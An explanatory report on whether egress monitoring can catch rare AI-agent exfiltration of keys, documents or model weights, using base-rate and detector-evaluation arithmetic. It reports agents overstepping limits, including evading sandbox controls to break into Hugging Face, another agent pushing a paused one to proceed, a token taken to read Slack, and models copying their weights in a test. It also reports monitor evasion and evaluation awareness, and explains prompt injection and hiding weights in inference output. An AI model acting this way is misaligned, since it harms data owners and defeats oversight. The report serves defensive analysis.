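# Can Network Monitoring Catch AI Agents Sending Out Data or Model Weights When Attempts Are Rare?

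## What an AI agent could send out and who watches the network

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or programming interfaces. Someone gives it a task. The model picks a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats, often many times. Much of this work needs a network. An agent that fixes a bug downloads software packages, and one that writes a market survey reads websites. The same connections can also send material out, such as a customer list, a password or, at an AI company, the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

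Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a protected environment. Organisations guard against it partly by confining agents to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to restrict what an agent can run and reach. They also use egress monitoring, which means recording and analysing outgoing network traffic to raise alarms or block transfers. In May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, and its foreign partners wrote that deployments need continuous monitoring, strict privilege controls and human oversight (ASD, 2026).

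The organisation's own security staff usually watch the network, and they can monitor more than an outside carrier can because the organisation owns it. Moriarty and Morton (2018) surveyed monitoring practice for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, in *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators*. They note that a large company owns its platforms, data and network, and that many such companies require staff to consent to monitoring as a condition of employment. Even so, corporate policies often let staff visit personal banking sites without interception. A sandbox for agents is easier to monitor than an office, because the organisation builds the machine and decides what the machine trusts, and the agent has no personal traffic to keep private.

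### What each observation point records

When an agent uploads a file to a website, several separate records of the upload can exist. Encryption removes much more information from some of these records than from others.

The most basic monitoring data is the connection record, or flow record, which a router or firewall writes for each connection between two machines. It lists the two addresses, the port numbers, the protocol, the times and the number of packets and bytes, like a line on an itemised phone bill. Corelight's *What is network traffic monitoring?*, a vendor's glossary, ranks flow data as the most common source for monitoring. Ordinary web encryption, TLS (Transport Layer Security), scrambles the content but leaves nearly all of this record intact. Moriarty and Morton say, with some qualifications, that encrypted content is effectively the same length as the original. Several protocols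 let a sender pad packets with filler, and newer web protocols mix several streams in one connection, so the byte count no longer measures one application's traffic. Some encrypted tunnels between sites also leave only the tunnel's two end addresses in the record.

A second trace comes from name lookups. Before connecting to a site, a machine normally sends the site's name to a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which returns a numerical address. The server's log shows which machine looked up which name and when, but not what the machine then sent to the site. In *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026) advise organisations to keep such logs for investigations, block harmful names in real time, and encrypt DNS traffic wherever feasible. An organisation that runs its own DNS server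 can still log encrypted queries, because the server has to read each query to answer it. The organisation loses the log only when its machines send their queries to someone else's server.

The site's name also appears when a TLS connection opens. Because one address may host many sites, the client has traditionally named the one it wants in an unencrypted opening message, and many monitoring tools read the name there. The name is becoming harder to read this way. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for encrypting the opening message. With this encryption, an observer can still tell which hosting provider the machine is contacting, but not which of the sites behind that provider. Rescorla and colleagues note that the name can still be exposed elsewhere, for instance through an unencrypted lookup or an address that serves only one site.

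An organisation can see more by routing all web requests through a proxy, an intermediary machine on its own network. A proxy that only passes encrypted traffic along records little beyond the destination and the size. A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate, which the organisation has told the sandbox to trust. It then decrypts the request, inspects the full page address and content, and encrypts the request again for the real destination. Moriarty and Morton warn that interception devices often have severe security defects, which can expose the data they inspect, and that faulty devices have delayed new versions of TLS. Even a decrypting proxy cannot read a file that another program, such as a backup tool, encrypted before the upload.

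Some companies used to read content by copying encrypted traffic and decrypting it with their own server's private key. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, deliberately prevents this. Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, explain that its designers wanted past sessions to stay secret even after someone compromises the server. Their project built alternatives, and NIST's *Now Available*, the announcement of the finished guide, reports that an enterprise can still inspect traffic inside its own data centres under TLS 1.3. These alternatives help with servers the organisation runs itself, including those that serve a model to users. The organisation still needs a decrypting proxy to read, on the network, what an agent sends to someone else's website, because it doesn't hold that website's keys.

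The last observation point is the machine itself. Software on the device can inspect data before encryption, and for an agent the equivalent is a log of every command and tool call. This is the most detailed record, but it sits on the machine under suspicion, so anyone who takes over that machine may be able to alter it.

Encryption hides the content of traffic from anyone who does not decrypt it, and increasingly hides the exact destination too. It does much less to hide volume, so the size of what an agent might send out matters a lot.

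### Keys, documents and weights

A password or access key takes up a few dozen bytes, often less than the headers of an ordinary web request, so counting bytes won't reveal the theft. A defender has to keep the key out of the agent's reach, restrict where the agent can connect, or read what the agent sends.

Documents and source code range from megabytes to gigabytes. At this size, how useful upload volume is as a clue depends on the machine's normal traffic. A two-gigabyte upload stands out on a machine that normally sends almost nothing, but is hard to notice on one that sends backups to cloud storage every night.

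Model weights are far larger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, roughly 25 billion times the size of a 40-byte key. Large models generally range from hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes. Anthropic made use of this size when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It limited the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold weights, and it treats unusual bandwidth as a sign of possible theft. The company called these controls preliminary and said it hoped to lower the limits enough to make it very difficult to copy out the weights before detection, even for an intruder who has broken deep into its systems.

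The size of the data therefore largely determines which defences can work. A volume cap that delays the transfer of a terabyte by months will not slow the transfer of a password. An allowlist, which permits traffic only to listed destinations, does not depend on size, but it helps only to the extent that those destinations are safe.

### Three ways it could happen

An agent may overstep while pursuing the task it was given. In August 2026 ASD drew attention to a small Australian case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had approved neither step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a far more serious case. In July 2026 models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls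 meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that a main driver was the agents' attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Nobody had directed them to do so. In such cases no one chose the payload or the destination in advance, so a monitor has no known pattern to look for.

In the second situation, an outsider manipulates the agent through something it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. A web page, email or file contains text phrased as an instruction, and the model may act on it because it receives both the user's request and this content as text. The outsider chooses where the data goes, and anything the agent's accounts can open is at risk, most plausibly keys and documents. OpenAI describes a similar problem among its own agents, which did not consistently distrust goals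 that other agents passed along. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline.

The third situation need not involve an agent. An intruder takes control of an inference server, a machine that holds the weights and answers users' requests. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study an intruder who hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. The provider cannot close that channel because its business is sending answers to users. In their example, the model is one terabyte and traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day, so one day's answers are as large as the model. The advantage that Anthropic seeks from the size of the weights is therefore much smaller here, and a normal-looking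 traffic volume is little evidence that no weights are leaving.

The three cases also differ in which evidence a defender can trust. With an overstepping or misled agent, the organisation usually still controls the machine and can compare the network record with the agent's commands and any written reasoning it has kept. With a captured server, the machine's logs are suspect, so the defender has to rely on equipment that the intruder does not control.

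### Why "normal" is hard to define

Many detectors learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag departures from it, which has some chance of working in an office. Moriarty and Morton list the usual warning signs, including bursts of traffic at odd hours and connections to unusual destinations. They also describe filters that block little-known websites. These filters cause few complaints because typical employees rarely visit such sites. Moriarty and Morton mention researchers as an exception, because they need colleagues' personal pages and brand-new sites.

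An agent looks much more like the researcher than the typical employee. It may run at three in the morning because someone queued the job then, and it may open forty unfamiliar sites in an hour because the task was to compare forty suppliers. Its behavior also changes with each assignment. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment that gave agents a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Some workloads were supposed to run without internet access while others needed limited browsing or downloads, so the strictness of the network rules varied. A baseline learned from one workload would therefore fit another badly.

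Detection gets harder when events are judged one at a time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, observes in its advice on agents that a package install, a credential lookup and an outbound request each look ordinary alone, and the breach shows only in the sequence. Defenders can judge longer stretches of activity, or they can narrow the range of normal traffic by restricting what is allowed. Since the incident, OpenAI has restricted outbound access across its research clusters to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and it also runs exfiltration and volume detection on the approved connections.

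### Counting true and false alarms

Any claim about how well a detector works depends on what the tester counted. The unit of analysis is what the detector judges each time, such as a packet, a connection, an agent session or a day of one machine's traffic. The base rate is the share of units that contain an exfiltration attempt. The detection rate is the share of attempts that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of units without an attempt that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms raised by actual attempts.

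The table uses invented figures, with the agent session as the unit.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an attempt | 9 (true alarms) | 1 (missed) | 10 |
| Innocent sessions | 100 (false alarms) | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All sessions | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The base rate here is 0.1%, the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is about 1%. Precision is therefore 9 out of 109, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve alarms are for innocent sessions. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for this calculation. The number of false alarms also depends on the unit being counted. One upload may be a single bad session among ten thousand or a few thousand bad packets among billions, so a 1% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms when the unit is packets.

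The alert budget is the number of alarms that staff and tools can investigate in a day. The question is in which of the three situations, if any, egress monitoring can catch a useful share of rare attempts to send out keys, documents or weights while keeping false alarms within that budget.

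## How rare attempts limit what an alarm can mean

In the table of invented figures above, one agent session in a thousand contained an attempt to send data out, and eleven of every twelve alarms were false. Real attempts are probably much rarer than that, although estimates vary a lot. When attempts become rarer, a detector still flags the same share of attempts and the same share of innocent sessions, but each alarm is less likely to be true. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the drop.

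### The precision formula

Write p for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate. Out of N sessions, pN contain an attempt, and the detector flags a share D of those. The other (1 − p)N sessions are innocent, and the detector flags a share F of them. N cancels out of the ratio of true alarms to all alarms, which leaves:

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

An organisation that runs ten times as many sessions at the same base rate of attempts gets ten times as many alarms, and the same share of them are real attempts.

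The formula is easier to use as odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a session contains an attempt are p to 1 − p. An alarm multiplies those odds by D/F, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For a detector that flags 90% of attempts and 1% of innocent sessions, this ratio is 90. Starting odds of one to ten become 90 to ten, so the alarm is very probably true, but starting odds of one to a million become only 90 to a million, so the alarm is almost certainly false.

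When attempts are rare, nearly all the improvement in precision has to come from fewer false alarms. The detection rate D can't go above 1, so a detector that improves from catching half of all attempts to catching all of them only doubles the odds that an alarm is a real attempt. The false alarm rate F can keep falling, and cutting it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies those odds by a thousand.

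### Axelsson's small computer installation

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

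He then imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The site produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. The detector judges events of ten records each. In the 1999 version of the paper, Axelsson calculates that this makes 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day.

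A detector that catches every intrusion at that false alarm rate would raise two true alarms and one false one each day, a precision of 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 0.7, precision only falls to 58%. A higher false alarm rate lowers precision far more. At 1 in 1,000, the detector still correctly clears 99.9% of innocent events, but the site gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion.

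How bad 2% is depends on who reads the alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, who would need at least half of the alarms to be true. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false, so the 50% requirement may be lenient.

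Axelsson required a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 or lower. In 1999 he doubted that any detector could reach it while still catching at least half of the intrusions. By 2000 he had compared this requirement with published test results. The detectors that look for unusual behaviour missed it by at least a factor of ten, but a few other systems came close. He thought that proving detectors cannot meet the requirement would take as much further work as showing that they can.

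The inputs are the weakest part of the argument. Axelsson calls the probabilities subjective, and he models only one kind of intrusion and one fixed size of event. But the same method works with other inputs, so anyone with better numbers can use them instead.

### A million agent sessions a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, and one session every 100 days contains an exfiltration attempt. The base rate is 1 in 100 million sessions, which is 2,000 times lower than Axelsson's. Assume the detector has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

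The company then gets 100 false alarms a day. Over 100 days, that makes 10,000 false alarms and an average of 0.9 true ones. About one alarm in 11,000 is true, a precision of 0.009%. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the detector could raise only one false alarm every 111 days on average, a false alarm rate of 9 in a billion.

When the detector raises no alarm, the session almost always contains no attempt, but mainly because attempts are so rare. The chance that a session contains an attempt is 1 in 100 million before the detector checks it and 1 in a billion if there is no alarm.

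The table shows how the result changes with the base rate and the unit of analysis. Every row covers 100 days and has a detection rate of 0.9. The machine-day rows spread the same sessions over 1,000 machines, with one attempt in the 100 days.

| What the detector judges | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session | 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
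| A session | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| A session | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.009% |
| A machine-day, false alarm rate 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| A machine-day, flagged if any session on it raises an alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 9,500 | 0.01% |

Alarm quality looks almost acceptable in the first row, but that row describes a company facing 100 attempts a day, which is a more serious problem than the quality of its alarms.

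The jump to 8% for machine-days rests on the demanding assumption that the detector can check all 1,000 sessions in a machine-day with the same overall false alarm rate it previously had on a single session. If the company keeps the old detector and flags a machine whenever any session on it raises an alarm, it will flag nearly one innocent machine-day in ten, and precision will barely improve. A longer unit helps only if it gives the detector new evidence, such as a daily upload total that no single session would reveal.

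Published results are hard to compare for the same reason. *Towards an information-theoretic framework of intrusion detection for composed systems* (Mages, Almgren and Rohner, 2022) advises converting detectors to a common unit before comparing them. One conversion it describes counts a connection as malicious if any of its packets is.

A company can also raise the base rate by monitoring fewer sessions. Suppose only 10,000 of the million daily sessions can reach anything worth stealing, and the one attempt per 100 days always comes from one of them. Monitoring only those sessions raises the base rate to 1 in a million and cuts false alarms from 100 a day to one. Precision is still only 0.9%, but one person can handle one alarm a day. This gain comes from access controls that keep most sessions away from the valuable data, with no change to the detector.

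### What a test can prove

A false alarm rate of 9 in a billion is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose a tester runs n innocent sessions through the detector and sees no false alarms. If the true false alarm rate is F, the chance of this result is (1 − F)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n times F is about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for estimating how common a complication might be when they have never seen one.

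Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100 million therefore takes 300 million innocent sessions with no false alarms. In the example, that is 300 days of the company's entire traffic. If one false alarm occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million sessions.

Even this is optimistic, because the 3/n rule treats the sessions as independent samples of the traffic the detector will face later. Agent sessions often come in batches, and ten thousand runs of the same job are closer to one test than to ten thousand. Later traffic may also include jobs unlike any in the test. Someone also has to check that the test sessions were innocent, since at one attempt per 100 days, 300 days of live traffic would contain about three real attempts.

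The detection rate is far easier to test. If a detector catches 90% of attempts, the chance that it catches 29 out of 29 is 0.9 to the 29th power, or just under 5%. So 29 test attempts without a miss are enough to show, at 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 90%. If the detector misses one, the tester needs 46 attempts. Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks use the same arithmetic, and the standard NASA method calls for 29 flawed specimens. But the result covers only attempts like the ones in the test. An agent that improvises, or an outsider who has studied the detector, may do something the tester didn't think of.

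A security team can check the detection rate in a few days, but checking the false alarm rate, which affects precision much more, may take a year of traffic.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that nobody has yet observed, warns that using a cautious upper bound can backfire when the bound goes into later predictions or decisions. If a test of 10 million innocent sessions produces no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3 in 10 million. Putting that bound into the precision formula gives a precision of about 3% in the agent example. But the true rate might be 1 in a billion, which is also compatible with the test and would give a precision of 90%. The paper recommends using everything known about the event and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation.

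A company that has seen no attempts in 100 million sessions can put the base rate of attempts below 3 in 100 million, provided it would have noticed one. If it uses that upper limit as its best estimate, it may greatly overstate the chance that an alarm reflects a real attempt.

### When it pays to check an alarm that is probably false

Alarms with low precision can still be worth checking. Suppose that checking one alarm costs $50. In the agent example, the company spends $5,000 a day, or $500,000 over 100 days, and catches 0.9 attempts on average, which is about $556,000 per caught attempt. The checks are worth the money if catching an attempt saves more than that. This is probably not the case for a password that the company can reset within minutes, but it might be for the weights of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

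Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) turned this reasoning into a general rule in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*. They define the cost ratio, C, as the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile when the odds that it is true are better than 1 to C. In the agent example, responding is worthwhile only if C is above roughly 11,100.

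They illustrate the rule with a cost ratio of 500 and a detector modelled on one from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency. With those figures, alarms are worth answering only if more than about 1 session in 15 million is an intrusion. If more than about 0.7% of sessions are intrusions, it is better to treat every session as one than to wait for an alarm. The company in the example has one attempt in 100 million sessions, which is below the lower limit, so this detector would be useless to it at that cost ratio.

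Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, reach the same conclusion by examining how a detector should be set. As attacks become rarer, the setting that minimises the organisation's losses moves towards one that never raises an alarm. They conclude that the organisation should hire more people, buy a better detector or use none. They make an exception for networks, such as a government's, where missing an intrusion would be unacceptable and there are enough staff to sort through the false alarms. A frontier AI company guarding its weights could plausibly claim the same exception more easily than a company guarding ordinary documents.

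The $556,000 figure is a minimum. Ulvila and Gaffney assume that the response to an alarm is immediate and effective. If the alarm comes in time for only half of the caught attempts, the loss each one would have caused has to be about $1.1 million for the checks to pay for themselves. The calculation also depends on the analyst recognising the true alarm, which is doubtful after thousands of false ones. If analysts dismiss half of the true alarms, the threshold doubles again. The cost calculation should therefore use a lower detection rate to account for Axelsson's worry that analysts lose faith in the alarms.

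An attacker can also change the base rate and the error rates. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that intruders choose how often to attack, and that some can send harmless traffic designed to set off alarms. They suggest setting a plausible range for each rate, then choosing the detector that performs best in the worst case within those ranges. This matters most when an outsider is manipulating the agent, because an agent that oversteps while pursuing its task isn't usually trying to overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

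### Scores that include the base rate

Researchers often compare detectors using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. The curve doesn't show the base rate, and when the base rate is very low, the part that matters is a thin strip at the left edge, where false alarm rates are close to zero. Cárdenas and colleagues remark that few people have an intuition for how much better a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is than 5 in 1,000.

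Precision takes the base rate into account, but it is a poor score by itself because a detector can reach very high precision by almost never raising an alarm. In *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues compare two detectors at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The first misses 1% of intrusions and has a false alarm rate of 0.2%. The second misses 30% and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The second has higher precision, 0.7% against 0.5%, although it misses thirty times as many intrusions.

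Gu and colleagues propose a score that they call intrusion detection capability, or C_ID. It starts from the entropy of the input, a standard measure of how uncertain an observer is about whether a given event is an intrusion. It then takes the mutual information between the input and the detector's output, which is the amount of that uncertainty that disappears once the observer knows whether there was an alarm:

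C_ID = mutual information / entropy of the input

A useless detector has a C_ID of 0 and a perfect one has a C_ID of 1. In the two-detector example, the one that misses only 1% scores 0.49 and the other scores 0.34, so the ranking reverses. The score also reflects how much false alarms matter. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector with a 10% false alarm rate that misses 10% of intrusions scores 0.14. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% raises the score to 0.31, while cutting the share of missed intrusions to 1% raises it only to 0.18.

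But a good C_ID doesn't mean that anyone can act on the alarms. The agent example has a C_ID of about 0.41, close to the 0.46 that Gu and colleagues calculate for the better of two detectors from the 1998 evaluation, at its best setting. Yet only one alarm in 11,000 is true in the agent example. C_ID is the proportion by which a detector reduces uncertainty about whether an attempt is happening. When attempts are this rare, there is very little uncertainty to begin with, so a detector can remove a large share of it and still leave each alarm almost certainly false.

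Gu and colleagues prefer C_ID to expected cost because estimates of cost are subjective and because, for some cost ratios, the expected cost doesn't depend on the detector at all. The second objection seems weak. The expected cost stops depending on the detector when the policy with the lowest expected cost is to ignore its alarms or to treat everything as an intrusion, and the detector has no value in that situation.

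The first objection is stronger, but it also applies to C_ID. Cárdenas and colleagues show that C_ID is itself an expected cost, except that the costs are set by a formula rather than chosen by the user. For the 1998 detector, the costs they derive give a cost ratio of about 59. Someone who tunes a detector by C_ID therefore accepts a judgement about costs without seeing it, and a ratio of 59 is far below the 11,100 that the agent example requires.

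Their own proposal is a graph of the detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each base rate. A security manager who doesn't know how common attempts are can see the tradeoff across the whole plausible range. This is probably the most useful of the measures for rare exfiltration attempts, as long as someone adds the number of alarms per day.

Few published tests go this far. *Are Intrusion Detection Studies Evaluated Consistently*, a review that found 159 relevant papers in a hand-checked sample, reports that researchers use many metrics and rarely consider the trade-offs between them.

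### Adding a second check

A second check on each alarm can improve precision far more than adjusting a threshold. Suppose that software examines every session the first detector flags, perhaps by comparing the upload with the agent's task, and keeps 90% of the true alarms but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones. Over 100 days, the 10,000 false alarms fall to 10, and the 0.9 true alarms fall to 0.81. Precision rises from 0.009% to about 7.5%, and a person reviews roughly one alarm every nine days. At $50 per review, each caught attempt costs about $670 in human time, plus the cost of running the software on 100 alarms a day. The second check also lowers the overall detection rate from 90% to 81%.

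A third check of the same quality would raise precision to almost 99%, with a detection rate of 73%. In theory, a few ordinary detectors seem enough to solve the base-rate problem.

In practice, the two checks make some of the same mistakes. The calculation assumes that the second check clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent sessions the first detector flagged, but those are likely to be the most unusual innocent sessions. Suppose 1% of the first detector's false alarms come from an unusual backup job, and the second check wrongly flags that job every time. This adds 100 false alarms over the 100 days, which raises the total from 10 to about 110 and cuts precision from 7.5% to 0.7%.

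Two detectors that both react to upload volume will overlap a great deal. A volume detector and a review of the agent's commands should overlap less, as long as the command log can be trusted.

Overlap among the true alarms has the opposite effect. If both checks detect the same obvious attempts, the second discards few of the true alarms it receives, and the combined detection rate stays closer to 90% than to 81%.

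Ulvila and Gaffney calculated how two independent detectors perform in combination. If the defender responds only when both raise an alarm, the two detection rates multiply, and so do the two false alarm rates. If the defender responds to either alarm, the shares of missed intrusions multiply, and the false alarm rates roughly add up. In one example, the first detector catches 72% of intrusions with 15 false alarms per 100,000 sessions, and the second catches 52% with 100 false alarms per 100,000. Requiring both alarms gives a detection rate of 37% and 15 false alarms per 100 *million* sessions. Responding to either gives a detection rate of 87% and 115 false alarms per 100,000 sessions.

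Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm becomes more worthwhile as attacks get rarer. At a cost ratio of 500, this rule has the lowest cost for this pair when fewer than about 1 session in 6 million is an intrusion. The pair remains worth using down to about 1 in 26 billion, while the better detector alone is worth using only down to 1 in 15 million. All of these figures depend on the detectors being independent, which Ulvila and Gaffney assume but do not test.

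They also consider a detector with no false alarms, which they assume would catch 30% of intrusions. Its alarms are worth answering however low the base rate is. A defender who can find one rule that innocent sessions never break should use it, even if it catches only a minority of attempts.

Mages and colleagues studied chains of detectors in more detail and found that tuning each detector to its own best setting does not necessarily produce the best chain. This makes sense because many false alarms at an early stage are acceptable if a later stage can remove them with little effort, but no later stage can recover an attempt that the first one missed.

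They also describe a more flexible way to combine alarms, from earlier work by Gu and others. The defender estimates how much more likely a pattern of alarms is during an attack than during innocent activity, and responds if that ratio exceeds a threshold set by the base rate and the costs. The ratio can also rank the alarms, so a team with time for twenty checks a day can check the twenty most suspicious sessions instead of the first twenty to arrive.

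### Waiting before acting

A defender can also wait after the first alarm and gather more evidence about the same user. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) analysed such policies in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. They reason that because hackers make up a tiny share of users, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. They calculated the best time to wait before acting on an alarm. Because that policy is hard to carry out in many situations, they also derived a simpler, short-sighted one. In their simulations, the simpler policy performed much like the best one and better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

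By the agent detector's figures, each alarm multiplies the odds of exfiltration by about 9,000. Suppose an account has a 1 in 100 million chance of being used for exfiltration, and the detector judges it once a day. After one alarm the chance is about 9 in 100,000, and after a second, independent alarm it is about 45%. But an innocent job that looks suspicious on Monday night will look just as suspicious on Tuesday night, in which case the second alarm adds almost no evidence. Checking repeatedly also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

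How long a defender can wait for more alarms depends on what is being sent out. If a strict cap limits outgoing volume, a defender may have weeks to collect a second and third alarm while model weights are leaving, but a single request is enough to send out a key.

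## Estimates of how often AI agents try to send data out

The example company above faced one exfiltration attempt in 100 million agent sessions, a base rate chosen only for illustration. Published figures are mostly far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports two of them. In tests designed to provoke mistakes, some models leaked data in more than one run in ten. When OpenAI replayed ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour of any kind in about one task in 1,600. Neither figure can be used directly in the precision formula, because neither measures how often agents in everyday use try to send data out.

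### Tests that tempt a model to leak

OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The tasks contained traps, such as ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often each model leaked data. The confirmation policy is a default instruction that tells the model when to stop and ask the user.

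| Model | Leaks without the confirmation policy | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut leaks by roughly 40% to 50% in the older models but made no visible difference to Astra's. OpenAI gives percentages without the number of runs, so the small rise from 4.3% to 4.5% may be due to chance. With the policy in place, data leaks were the most common harm Astra still caused.

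These rates overstate how often agents leak data in ordinary work because every task contained a trap. If one everyday task in 1,000 contained a similar trap, a 4.5% leak rate would mean about one leak per 22,000 everyday tasks. Nobody knows what share of real tasks contain such traps, and it surely differs between companies.

A test that tempts a model to misbehave can also understate the risk if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested Astra for sabotage and strategic deception. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

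Evidence about models copying their own weights is thinner. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a few cases in which the model took a fictional opportunity to send its weights to an outside server, generally after it was told that it was about to be retrained for extremely harmful purposes. Anthropic gave no rate, and a rate from such a contrived scenario would be of little use to a security team. Anthropic's later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview still treats "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as a separate risk pathway.

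### Replays of ordinary coding work

OpenAI's best evidence on everyday use comes from a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had the new model redo the final turn. Another language model simulated the agent's tool responses, so the agent's actions never reached a live system. A monitor then read the agent's reasoning and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

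Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This includes uploading code, credentials or personal data to an unapproved service, but also deleting cloud data or switching off a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. At most 34 of Astra's flagged tasks therefore involved an upload, or 1 in 1,600 tasks. Allowing for chance variation, that upper limit could be anywhere between 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 1,100.

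The number of uploads may be much lower than 34, since none of the four examples OpenAI describes is an upload to an outside service. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. To a network monitor, this would probably have looked like an ordinary connection to Slack.

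The count could be wrong in several ways:

- The 34 flags are alarms, and some of them may be false.
- The monitor may have missed cases. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.
- Each replay covers one turn, while a full session gives the agent many chances to misbehave.
- The replays were not perfectly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real version of a task, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.
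- Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of replays, against 0.76% in the original traffic.

Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, so a deliberate attempt to smuggle out weights would probably count as level 4. Neither model received a level-4 flag. Zero cases in 54,218 tasks puts the rate below 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000, with 95% confidence by the 3/n rule.

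That is a weak guarantee, because at a million sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 18,000 would still mean 55 such sessions every day. The example company's detector catches 90% of attempts and flags 1 innocent session in 10,000. Its precision would be 33% at that rate, compared with 0.009% at the base rate of 1 in 100 million. OpenAI's result of zero is consistent with both rates, so it barely narrows down how far an analyst should trust an alarm.

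The bound of 1 in 18,000 assumes that the monitor would have caught every level-4 case. If it catches half, the bound doubles to 1 in 9,000. The bound also treats the tasks as independent. Suppose the 54,218 tasks came from 2,000 projects, and a model either misbehaves throughout a project or not at all. The test would then contain only 2,000 independent observations, and the bound would rise to 1 in 670.

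### How often hidden instructions work

Developers publish more numbers on prompt injection. OpenAI's own automated attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool-use and computer-use agents. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

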